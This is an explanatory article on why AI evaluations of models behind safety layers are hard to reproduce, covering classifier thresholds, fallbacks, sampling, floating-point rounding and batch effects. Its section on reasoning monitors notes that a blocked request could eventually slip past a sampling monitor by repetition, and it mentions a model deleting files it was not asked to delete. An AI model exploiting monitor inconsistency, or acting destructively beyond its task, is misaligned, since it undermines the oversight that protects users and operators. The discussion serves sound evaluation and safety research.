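# Nondeterministic safety layers and the reproducibility of AI evaluations

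## What is tested when a model sits behind a safety layer

In an AI evaluation, someone gives an AI system inputs, marks the outputs according to a rule, and reports how often they pass. Companies, governments and outside researchers use evaluations to compare language models, to decide whether a model is safe to release, and to check that an update has not broken anything. Many products now surround the model with a safety layer, meaning any component outside the main model that can block, alter or redirect a request or an answer for safety reasons. A score from such a product describes the model and its safety layer together, although it usually carries the model's name.

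A safety layer makes a model's score harder to interpret. Both the model and the layer can respond differently to the same request, and the developer can change the layer without renaming the product. The US standards agency NIST wrote in early 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

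### The path of one request

Suppose a researcher is testing how well a model finds security flaws, and one test item is a short program with a hidden bug. Software called a harness sends test items to the system, collects the answers and computes the score. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, calls each attempt at an item a trial. Anthropic runs several trials per item because outputs vary between runs.

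The request may first go to an input classifier. A safety classifier is a model in the safety layer that reads text, or the main model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), and returns a harm score. The developer sets a threshold, and any score above it triggers an action, usually a block, which means the safety layer stops the request or answer. With a threshold of 0.80, a request that scores 0.79 goes through and one that scores 0.81 is blocked.

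Developers choose the threshold largely by how many harmless requests they are willing to have blocked. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set it so that the classifiers would block 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chats. A lower threshold would have blocked more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. By moving the threshold, a developer can change which test items get an answer without changing the main model.

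Developers also arrange classifiers in different ways. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) put one classifier before the main model and another after it, to check the answer as the model writes it. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and answer together. To save compute, they then had a lightweight classifier screen all traffic and pass roughly a tenth of it to a more accurate one, and they blocked only exchanges that scored above both thresholds. In the last version, the lightweight classifier is a linear probe, which computes little more than a weighted sum of the main model's activations.

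Sharma and colleagues' design blocked 0.38% of real traffic, while the last version flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial. A tester who knows only that the safeguards were on cannot tell which rate applies.

If the item gets through, the main model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

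probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the raw score of token i, and T is the temperature, which sets how widely the probabilities spread. Sampling means choosing the next token at random according to these probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, whose raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

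| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

Two independent runs of this agent pick different tokens about 53% of the time at temperature 1.0 and about 24% of the time at 0.5. Each chosen token affects the scores the model computes next, so an early difference can grow into a different answer or, for an agent, a different action. Greedy decoding, also called temperature 0, always takes the most probable token, which removes the random draw. Some variation remains because a provider's servers can compute slightly different scores for the same input.

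The output classifier, or the exchange classifier, scores the answer as the model samples it, so a chance difference in wording can put one answer above the threshold and another below it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns developers who build on Claude models that a block can arrive before any output or partway through an answer, and they have to allow for both.

### Blocks, refusals and fallbacks

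A refusal is an answer in which the main model, the one under test, declines to help. A block also leaves the user without help, but it comes from a component that the developer can retune separately, so testers have good reason to distinguish the two.

Published terminology blurs the distinction between a model's own refusal and a block by a safety classifier. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) calls the two distinct, but Anthropic's interface gives both the stop reason "refusal". A category such as "cyber" or "bio" identifies the classifier behind a block, but some blocks fit no named category, so the tester receives none. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, blurs the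 distinction further. It defines refusals as cases in which models decline tasks "due to safeguards", which could cover both.

When a safety layer blocks a request, the system can use a fallback, sending the request to a different, usually less capable, model that answers instead. Anthropic's customers, for example, can arrange a fallback from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. Which model answers can then depend on circumstances unrelated to the test item. If the fallback model is overloaded, Anthropic returns the block. Once a conversation has fallen back, the service keeps a record for about an hour and sends later turns straight to the fallback model, but Anthropic describes this routing as best-effort and tells developers to expect the requested model to run again at any time.

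What is tested also depends on whether the answer is streamed. If the safety layer blocks a streamed answer partway through, the fallback model continues from the partial text, whereas without streaming it starts over. The response includes the name of the model that answered, but a harness that logs only the requested model loses that information.

Inspect, an evaluation harness from the UK's AI Security Institute, still scores blocked items by default. A blocked item typically gets zero, which Inspect's *Fallbacks* page describes as "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". The short program with the hidden bug would then count against a model that had never seen it. A tester can change the setting so that every block raises an error instead.

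A grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, marks each answer as pass or fail, or as safe or harmful. A program that checks for an exact string always gives the same mark to the same answer, but Anthropic lists non-determinism as a weakness of language-model graders. A language-model grader may also sit behind its own safety layer. Inspect lets testers set separate rules for when the tested model declines and when the grader declines.

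### Repeatability and reproducibility

Two runs can diverge at many points, so it matters whether a tester claims repeatability or reproducibility. Repeatability means getting the same result when the same team reruns the same test on the same configuration. Reproducibility means getting a consistent result when another team, or the same team later, repeats the test from its written record.

Suppose a team runs 200 items on a hosted model on Monday and again on Tuesday, and gets pass rates of 71% and 72%. If the team stated in advance that it expected agreement within two points, the result is repeatable. Six months later, a second team follows the published record, using the same items, model name and temperature, and gets 58%. In the meantime, the developer has lowered a classifier threshold, which the record did not list. The first team made no mistake, but its result was only repeatable,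 not reproducible.

Sources use "reproducibility" in different senses, so it helps to check which one is meant. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) adapted its terms from the vocabulary of physical measurement. An early version of its *Artifact Review and Badging* reserved "reproducibility" for results obtained by a different team with a different experimental setup. In *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), ACM swapped that term with "replicability", so "reproducibility" now means that a different team obtained the result with the same setup. The older version's standard of agreement "with stated precision" is still useful because it leaves room for systems that behave randomly.

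The National Academies, in *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), define reproducibility as consistent computational results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and in many cases expect almost bit-for-bit agreement. A sampled answer from a hosted model will rarely meet that standard. The National Academies also tie reproducibility to transparency and count proprietary code as an obstacle, and a commercial safety layer consists largely of such code. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the inference settings, the scoring configuration and whether safeguards were on or off. These records would have only partly helped the second team, because the safeguards were on both times.

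### Regression tests and flaky tests

Software engineers have long worked with tests that are supposed to give the same verdict every time, and two of their terms carry over.

A regression test is one that engineers rerun after a change to check that previously acceptable behaviour is still acceptable. Ziftci and Cavalcanti, two engineers at Google, say that one of its key assumptions is a deterministic result, meaning that the test either always passes or always fails with the same code and configuration.

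A flaky test can both pass and fail on the same code, so a failure "may or may not mean that there's a new problem" (Listfield, 2017, *Where do our flaky tests come from?*).

AI developers have adopted regression tests from software engineering. Anthropic advises that a regression suite for an AI agent should pass nearly 100% of the time, so that a drop in the score indicates that something has broken. Agents perform many tasks much less reliably than that. An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials will pass three in a row only about 42% of the time, even when nothing has broken.

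The definition of a flaky test refers to "the same code". A software engineer can usually confirm from the version history that the code hasn't changed, but someone who tests a hosted AI product from outside sees only a model name and a response. When the verdict changes, the cause may be chance or an unannounced update by the developer.

### Two imaginary systems

Two hypothetical systems illustrate the difference between chance and unannounced change. System A's responses vary randomly, but its owner has frozen and recorded its entire configuration: the model's weights, the classifiers, the thresholds and the sampling settings. System B gives the same answer to the same input between updates, but its owner updates it every month without notice. In March, a team sends the same borderline request to each system 1,000 times. System A declines it 203 times, while System B answers it every time.

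In September another team tries to check both results. It sets up System A from the record and sends the request 1,000 times. If the true rate of declining is 20%, the new count will fall between 175 and 225 about 95% of the time. A count of 210 would support the March result, while a count of 300 would show that the record or the original count was wrong. The team then sends the request to System B, which declines all 1,000 times. The March team may have made an error, or the owner may have changed the system since then. Sending more requests would not settle which, because they would all go to the September version.

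A later team can therefore check the random system but not the deterministic one. Determinism means only that a single configuration gives the same output for the same input. Reproducibility also requires a sufficient record and a configuration that somebody can still run.

Hydari and Iqbal explain that a computer's "random" draws normally come from a deterministic algorithm that starts from a number called a seed. Two copies of a model with the same weights, input, software, numerical conditions and seed will therefore sample the same text, token for token. If its seeds were recorded, System A could replay its 203 declines in their original order. Hydari and Iqbal also warn against relying on temperature 0 to make a deployed system's results repeatable, since a provider can update the model and guardrails can route cases differently.

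The advantage shifts to System B when the aim is to notice a change as it happens. A tester who has kept System B's old answers needs to send each input only once, because a single different answer proves that the system has changed, at least for that input. If System A's owner secretly raised its refusal rate from 20% to 22%, the tester would need thousands of trials to distinguish the change from chance.

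Commercial products tend to combine the drawbacks of both systems. They sample their answers, as System A does, and their owners update them, as System B's owner does, often without keeping a public record of the safety layer's settings. Anyone who evaluates such a product has to ask how far someone else can check the results and how a tester can detect a change in the product's behaviour.

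## Why the same model gives different answers to the same input

Even without a safety layer, a model whose weights never change can answer the same request differently each time. Most products pick tokens at random. Servers round their arithmetic differently depending on how busy they are, and the machine an agent works on may have more memory in one run than in another. Testers who run a model on their own hardware can remove most of this variation, though doing so has drawbacks. Customers of a commercial service can remove far less, and they can no longer set the temperature on many newer models.

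### Random sampling

A tester can in principle reproduce random sampling by fixing its seed, but this may not be enough on a shared server. The server processes many requests as a group, and a request can change position in the group before its answer is finished. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore ties the random-number generator to the request, so that changing position does not change the random numbers it gets. *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic mode of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. Answers with a fixed seed still changed in all 20 test cases where another request in the group used different sampling settings.

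In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured how much scores vary between runs. They collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, using three models and two kinds of agent software. A score based on one run per problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they picked. At temperature 0, the standard deviation was still above 1.5 points, so the random choice of tokens cannot be the only cause.

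### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1000, 4, 3 and 3. Working from left to right, it rounds 1004 to 1000, then loses each 3 in the same way, so the total is 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, 1000 + 4 still rounds to 1000, but 3 + 3 makes 6, and 1000 + 6 rounds to 1010.

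Many language models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.008, but adding each of them to 1 in turn gives exactly 1. Both orders give the same result in FP32, a 32-bit format.

Higher precision makes rounding errors smaller but does not remove them. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025) includes a test that adds eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, using ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. The total should always be zero, but the test produced 102 different totals. A language model adds up long lists of numbers many times for every token it writes.

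### How other people's traffic changes an answer

The order in which the server adds numbers depends on how many other people are using it, so the same input can give different answers.

A graphics processor (GPU) works most efficiently on many requests at once, so the serving software collects requests into a batch. Requests join and leave the batch between tokens, so it can change size while the server is still writing an answer.

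Batch size affects how the GPU divides its work. Zhao and colleagues describe a GPU with two processing units that adds four numbers for each request. If there is only one request, the GPU splits the sum to keep both units busy. One unit adds the first two numbers, the other adds the last two, and the GPU combines the results. With four requests, there is enough work for both units, so each unit takes whole requests and adds all four numbers from left to right. In the three-digit arithmetic above, the sum for a request with the numbers 1000, 4, 3 and 3 would be 1010 when the request is alone and 1000 when it is in a batch of four.

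Real differences are much smaller than that and rarely change the next token, but they can when the two most probable tokens have almost the same probability. Yuan and colleagues show two runs of the same question that diverged at one word. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose a different word in each run.

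A single changed word can then redirect the rest of the answer. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, then repeated them on a server handling about six requests per second. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, and a few matched for all 512. After the first differing token, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

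The same input can give different results when it is computed in batches of different sizes. Thinking Machines Lab computed one row of a matrix multiplication alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and the two results for that row differed. When it repeated one multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. Many explanations of the variation leave out the batch and suggest instead that the order of addition depends on which of the GPU's thousands of parallel threads finishes first. Yuan and colleagues, for example, wrote that results can differ with the order in which threads execute. This is true of some GPU programs, which add each partial result to the total as soon as it arrives. Thinking Machines Lab found that the programs a language model uses to compute its next token normally do not work this way.

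A server that received the same requests in the same batches would therefore return the same answers every time. Users see variation because they cannot see or control what everyone else is sending. A tester who repeats a request on a quiet server may get the same answer every time and wrongly conclude that the system is deterministic. Yuan and colleagues varied the batch size and the hardware, and their results fit this explanation at least as well as the one about threads.

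Thinking Machines Lab tested its explanation on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. It requested 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0, each 1,000 tokens long, and got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The company then replaced the GPU programs with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical. The test covered one prompt on one model, but the fix removed all the variation, which is strong evidence that differences in batch size had caused it.

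### How far rounding moves scores

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on benchmark scores in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a paper featured at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They ran four models at temperature 0 in 12 configurations, covering every combination of GPU type (NVIDIA's L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32 requests). The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points.

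| Model | AIME'24 (mathematics), BF16 | MATH500 (mathematics), BF16 | LiveCodeBench-Easy (programming), BF16 | Largest of the three in FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 1.67 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 2.31 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The largest figure, 9.15, is a standard deviation, so the best and worst scores must have differed by at least six of the 30 problems in AIME'24, or 20 points. The study's abstract describes it as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which could be misread as a nine-point gap between those scores. A test this short exaggerates the effect, since each problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point.

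FP32 removed nearly all of the variation. In BF16, more than 90% of the first model's MATH500 answers differed somewhere between configurations, compared with 2.2% in FP32. But FP32 doubles the memory and time a model needs. Yuan and colleagues suggest storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before each calculation. This uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of differing answers below 3.4%.

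Random sampling makes the effect of rounding harder to isolate. When Yuan and colleagues averaged 16 sampled runs per configuration on AIME'24, the first model's average had a standard deviation across configurations of 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 runs, these fell to 0.4 and 0.7, so the average varied more in the more precise format. They attributed this reversal to the small number of problems. It also suggests that much of the remaining variation came from random sampling.

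All four of those models are small. Xin and colleagues tested two larger ones, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Llama-3.1-70B, changing only the load on the server. They gave each model the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark at temperature 0, sending 8 problems at a time, then 64, then all of them at once. Across the three runs, Qwen's wording changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33, while Llama's wording changed on 484 and its final answer on 16. Each model's overall accuracy moved by only 0.3 points, because the changes largely cancelled out. Someone comparing average scores could ignore that difference, but a check of individual items for changes in behaviour would find up to 33 without any change to the model.

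### The computer an agent works on

An agent writes programs, installs software and runs tests, so its score also depends on the computer it uses. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks in six setups with different resource limits. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on a computer's command line. The strictest setup shut a task down as soon as it used more than the benchmark's recommended memory and processing power. The model scored 6 points higher in the most generous setup, which had no limit, than in the strictest.

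When Anthropic raised the resource limit to three times the recommended level, the share of tasks that failed because of the infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the score rose by almost 4 points, while infrastructure failures fell by only another 1.6 percentage points.

With enough extra resources, agents could use methods that were impossible under tighter limits. In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models first install many data-science packages. This works under a generous memory limit, but under a tight one the machine runs out of memory before the agent starts writing its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which needs much less memory. The limit can therefore affect which model performs better.

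Running every task a hundred times on the strictest setup would not have exposed this problem. It would have produced a precise score, but a team using a machine with more resources would have got a different one. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten runs each. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the test setups are documented and match. It has also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because its service responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it has not measured this.

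Infrastructure trouble can also change which items a test includes. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for this reason.

Agents that use live web pages or databases can also give different answers because the contents can change between runs. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed does not stop a web page from changing. They suggest giving the agent a saved copy, or recording what each tool returned and replaying it.

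### Batch-invariant computation and its cost

Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem with batch-invariant computation, in which the GPU adds the numbers for each request in the same order, however many other requests are in the batch. Any fixed rule for splitting the sum is inefficient for some batch sizes. In the example with two processing units, if the GPU always split the sum in half, a request would get 1010 in a batch of any size, but the GPU would do an unnecessary extra step when there were four requests. If it never split the sum, one unit would be idle whenever there was only one request.

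The hardest part to fix was attention, the operation that lets a model draw on earlier text. The GPU has to split this work when the text is long, and the number of pieces normally depends on how busy the GPU is. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of the pieces instead, so a text of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 tokens and one of 232. In a test with 1,000 requests, vLLM, a widely used serving program, took 26 seconds with its normal settings. The company's first version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42.

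In January 2026, Gond and colleagues reported larger slowdowns, with the batch-invariant program for matrix multiplication running 63% slower than the standard one. They also showed that one request for a deterministic answer can slow down the other requests in its batch. A server running SGLang produced 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, SGLang put the whole batch through the slower programs, and output fell to about 415 tokens per second.

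The system LLM-42 writes each answer the fast way and checks it afterwards. It recomputes recent tokens in groups of a fixed size, so the order of addition is always the same. If a recomputed token differs from the original, the system discards everything after the last token that matched and continues from there. Users see tokens only after the check. More than half of the requests needed no correction. Requests that do not need determinism skip the check.

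Zhao and colleagues kept the batch size constant instead. Their system processes each prompt alone, then fills any empty places in the batch with dummy entries while it writes the answers. They found that batch-invariant programs could cut a server's output by up to 74%, and that their system produced 15% to 324% more output than those programs.

In November 2026, Xin and colleagues reduced the slowdown much further. They noticed that many fast GPU programs already add numbers in a consistent order, and that the batch affects the answer only because the server uses it to choose between programs. Their system, Detent, fixes the few values that determine that choice. On the two larger models from the GSM8K test, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM.

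Xin and colleagues also adapted LLM-42 to run on the same version of SGLang, with a smaller model. LLM-42's typical response time was about four to five times Detent's when every request had to be deterministic, and still 15% to 20% longer when only 2% of requests did. But Detent's overhead stays low only if it is tuned to the expected traffic. In one case, settings chosen for a different kind of traffic made it more than four times slower.

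Detent guarantees identical answers only when the model, hardware arrangement and settings stay the same. Batch-invariant programs can likewise give different results when the type of GPU changes. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents ReproFuse, a system that restricts the calculations to operations that give identical results on every type of GPU it supports.

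### What customers of commercial services cannot control

All of these methods require control of the server. A customer of a hosted model sends a request and a few settings, while the provider chooses the batch size, the type and number of GPUs, and the number format. Hydari and Iqbal conclude that setting a seed usually cannot remove the resulting variation. A provider could now offer deterministic answers with modest overhead, but customers cannot make a hosted model deterministic themselves.

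Customers could once at least turn off random sampling by setting the temperature to 0. Many newer models no longer allow this. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warned on October 7 that code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 could fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, because a request that sets the temperature can return an error. The same applies to top-p and top-k, two settings that restrict sampling to the most probable tokens. Anthropic's developer reference pages state that no model released after Claude Opus 4.6 supports setting either of them. LiteLLM, which connects applications to models from many companies, lists an error for any non-default temperature on Claude Fable 5.1.

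OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, ignores the temperature setting for Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. With no error to alert the tester, a harness could record a temperature of 0 for answers that the model had sampled at random.

OpenAI has imposed similar limits. An error message posted in the thread *GPT-5 models* on the company's developer forum shows that GPT-5 mini rejected a temperature of 0.2 and accepted only the default of 1. With GPT-5.4, customers could set the temperature only if they turned reasoning off, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in a code change on GitHub. OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra states that customers cannot turn reasoning off for that model or for GPT-6.1 Sol. If the GPT-5.4 rule still applies, they cannot set the temperature for either model.

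Reasoning also adds variation. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that these models decide when and how much to think, and that developers cannot switch this off. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, works the same way. Two runs of the same request can therefore involve different amounts of thinking, and a longer text gives a small rounding difference more chances to change a token. Because testers cannot set the temperature to 0, they have to estimate the variation by repeating each item.

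The loss of temperature settings also affects some safety layers. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source tool that can use a language model to check requests and answers, set the temperature to 0.001 to make its checks nearly deterministic. OpenAI's reasoning models rejected the setting, so *fix(llm): filter temperature parameter for OpenAI reasoning models* (Pouyanpi, 2025) removed it for those models, which now run the safety checks at the default temperature of 1.

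## How a safety decision can change between identical requests

A safety layer can block a request on Monday and allow the same request on Tuesday, even though its operator has changed nothing. How likely this is depends mainly on what the layer checks. Some classifiers check only the request, which is the same on both days, while others also check the model's answer, which usually differs. A reasoning monitor is a language model that generates an analysis before its verdict, so its verdict can vary even when the request and answer are the same.

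### The probability of a block

Let S be the score that a classifier gives in one run of a request x, and t the threshold. The block probability is then

P(block | x) = P(S > t)

The classifier's score S can differ between runs for two reasons. If the classifier reads the answer, the model may have sampled a different answer. Rounding and batch size can also change the score slightly. If neither has any effect, S is the same every time and the block probability is either 0 or 1.

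If a request is blocked with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 9.5% when p is 5% and peaks at 50% when p is 50%. The chance that n runs do not all agree is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 5%, this is 23% over five runs and 64% over 20, so a flip rate means little unless the tester also reports the number of runs.

### Classifiers that read only the request

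Google guards Gemini with activation probes, small classifiers that read the main model's activations and add almost nothing to the cost. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained such probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A probe triggers an action when

σ(f(X) + b) > τ

Here X is the activations from one layer in the middle of the model, f is the probe, b is a constant learned in training, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The threshold τ is the same as t above.

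Nothing in this rule is random, so only numerical noise can change the verdict on a repeated request. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and rounding makes scores vary in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.001. The classifier will practically never block a request whose score averages 0.790. It will block one that averages 0.798 in about 2% of runs, one at exactly 0.800 in half of them, and one at 0.802 in about 98%. The size of the noise is invented, but if it is small, the verdict will flip only for requests that score very close to the threshold. A test set of plainly harmless and plainly harmful requests might show no flips.

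Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade, which widens the range of scores where the decision can flip. The system lets a request through if the probe's score is at or below a lower threshold, and acts on it if the score is at or above an upper one. Between the two, where the probe is least certain, the system asks a language model and looks for a verdict in its written reply. In one version, 8% of requests went to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, though with wide error bars. If Flash samples its reply at random, the verdict can vary for any request in that 8%.

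On the first turn of a conversation, the model's randomness can't affect a classifier that reads only the input. On later turns it can, because the input includes the model's earlier answers. By its fiftieth call, an agent is sending 49 sampled outputs and its tools' results, and no two runs will send exactly the same text.

### Classifiers that read the answer

The exchange classifier built by Cunningham and colleagues first scores the request alone. It then scores the request and the answer together, again and again, as the model writes. One score above the threshold stops the rest of the answer, so the block probability depends on the highest score the exchange reaches:

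P(block | x) = P(maxₖ s(x, y₁…yₖ) > t)

In this formula, y₁…yₖ are the first k tokens of the sampled answer, and s is the score for the exchange up to that point. Other things being equal, a longer answer gives the score more chances to cross the threshold.

Take a borderline chemistry question that scores well below the threshold by itself. In this invented example, the model gives one of three kinds of answer:

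| Kind of answer | Share of runs | Highest score from an exchange classifier | Chance that a reasoning monitor blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 60% | 0.10 | 0% |
| General outline | 30% | 0.70 | 20% |
| Detailed steps | 10% | 0.90 | 90% |

With a threshold of 0.80, the exchange classifier blocks the question in 10% of runs. It always gives the same score to the same text, so all of the variation comes from the main model. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.65, the classifier also blocks the outlines, and the block rate rises to 40%. A classifier that read only the question would let it through every time at either threshold.

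Cunningham and colleagues designed their probe so that a single odd token would not trigger it. In training, they averaged its raw scores over 16 tokens. In use, they took a running average that gives older tokens progressively less weight. Averaging makes the verdict less sensitive to the chance choice of one word, but it can't keep the verdict consistent when the model refuses in one run and gives detailed steps in the next.

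Their final system, the cascade in which a probe screens all traffic, adds another point at which a verdict can change. If the probe's score exceeds a first threshold, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two raw scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

A positive raw score points towards harm and a negative one away from it. If the probe gives 2.0 and the second classifier gives −3.0, the combined score is −0.25, so the second classifier has outweighed the probe. In the trial where this system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of it, so more than 99% of the escalated exchanges went through.

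When the probe's score falls close to the first threshold, the second classifier checks the exchange in some runs but not in others. This changes the outcome only if the combined score would have led to a block. To find out why a decision changed, a developer therefore needs to log the scores from both stages, while an outside tester sees only whether the answer stopped.

### Monitors that write before they decide

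OpenAI uses a reasoning monitor for its most serious categories of misuse. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a two-tier system that scans every conversation. Fast classifiers first check whether the text concerns cybersecurity or biological and chemical risks. If any classifier flags the text, it goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model that determines which part of OpenAI's list of threats, if any, the answer falls under. The system blocks answers in the high-risk categories. During testing, OpenAI let outside experts read the monitor's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before its verdict.

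Two of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, have a further safeguard for higher-risk uses. Activation classifiers monitor the main model as it writes and can pause delivery of the answer. A separate check then determines whether the content is harmful, and the system either blocks the answer or resumes sending it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the same arrangement for the newer model.

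A reasoning monitor may give a category instead of a score, so there is no S to compare with a threshold. Let q(x, y) be the probability that the monitor blocks request x with answer y. The block probability for the request is the average of q(x, y) over the answers the model might sample:

P(block | x) = Σ P(y | x) × q(x, y), added up over all answers y

For the chemistry question in the table, this gives 0.30 × 20% + 0.10 × 90% = 15%. If the monitor samples its text, as other reasoning models do, its verdict can change even when it receives the same question and answer twice. An exchange classifier would give the same verdict both times, apart from rounding effects.

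In OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult examples, the GPT-5.6 monitor caught 94.8% of those in biology and 80.6% of those in cybersecurity. These rates don't measure how consistently the monitor decides on the same example. A monitor that always misses the same fifth of the examples would score about 80%, and so would one that has a one-in-five chance of missing each example on every attempt. A user could eventually get a caught request past the second monitor by repeating it, but not past the first.

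In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent unmodified inputs to several systems two more times. For Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing text, 1.0% of moderation verdicts changed, compared with 4.0% to 8.6% of repeated cases for language-model judges.

GPT-6 Astra also has a monitor that looks for misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deleting files the user did not ask it to delete. The monitor reads the model's chain of thought and actions, and can pause or end a conversation. It runs alongside the model without holding up each step, so the model may get further in one run than in another before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before it does.

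Two testers who give Astra the same task through different programming interfaces can also be testing different safety layers. OpenAI does not run this monitor on Astra in its Chat Completions interface. In the newer Responses interface, it monitors requests that have no lasting conversation identifier but cannot automatically pause them.

### How often models change their own refusals

If a safety layer checks the model's answer, its consistency depends on how consistently the model responds to harmful requests. In *The Instability of Safety* (current version October 2026), Larsen measured this consistency in four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Larsen gave each model 876 harmful prompts from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and ran each prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled each of the 70,080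 answers as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

Between 18% and 28% of prompts got more than one label across the 20 runs, depending on the model. The table shows the share of prompts that flipped:

| Model | Temperature 0, five runs | Temperature 1.0, five runs | All four temperatures, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
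| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

The last column overstates what a user of one fixed configuration would see, because it combines runs at different temperatures. The middle column is a better guide for a product that always samples at temperature 1.0. Some prompts flipped even at temperature 0, partly because of rounding and partly because the grader labeled responses inconsistently. Qwen 2.5 produced the same text in all five temperature 0 runs for only 18% of prompts, but 9% of prompts flipped, so most changes in wording did not change the decision.

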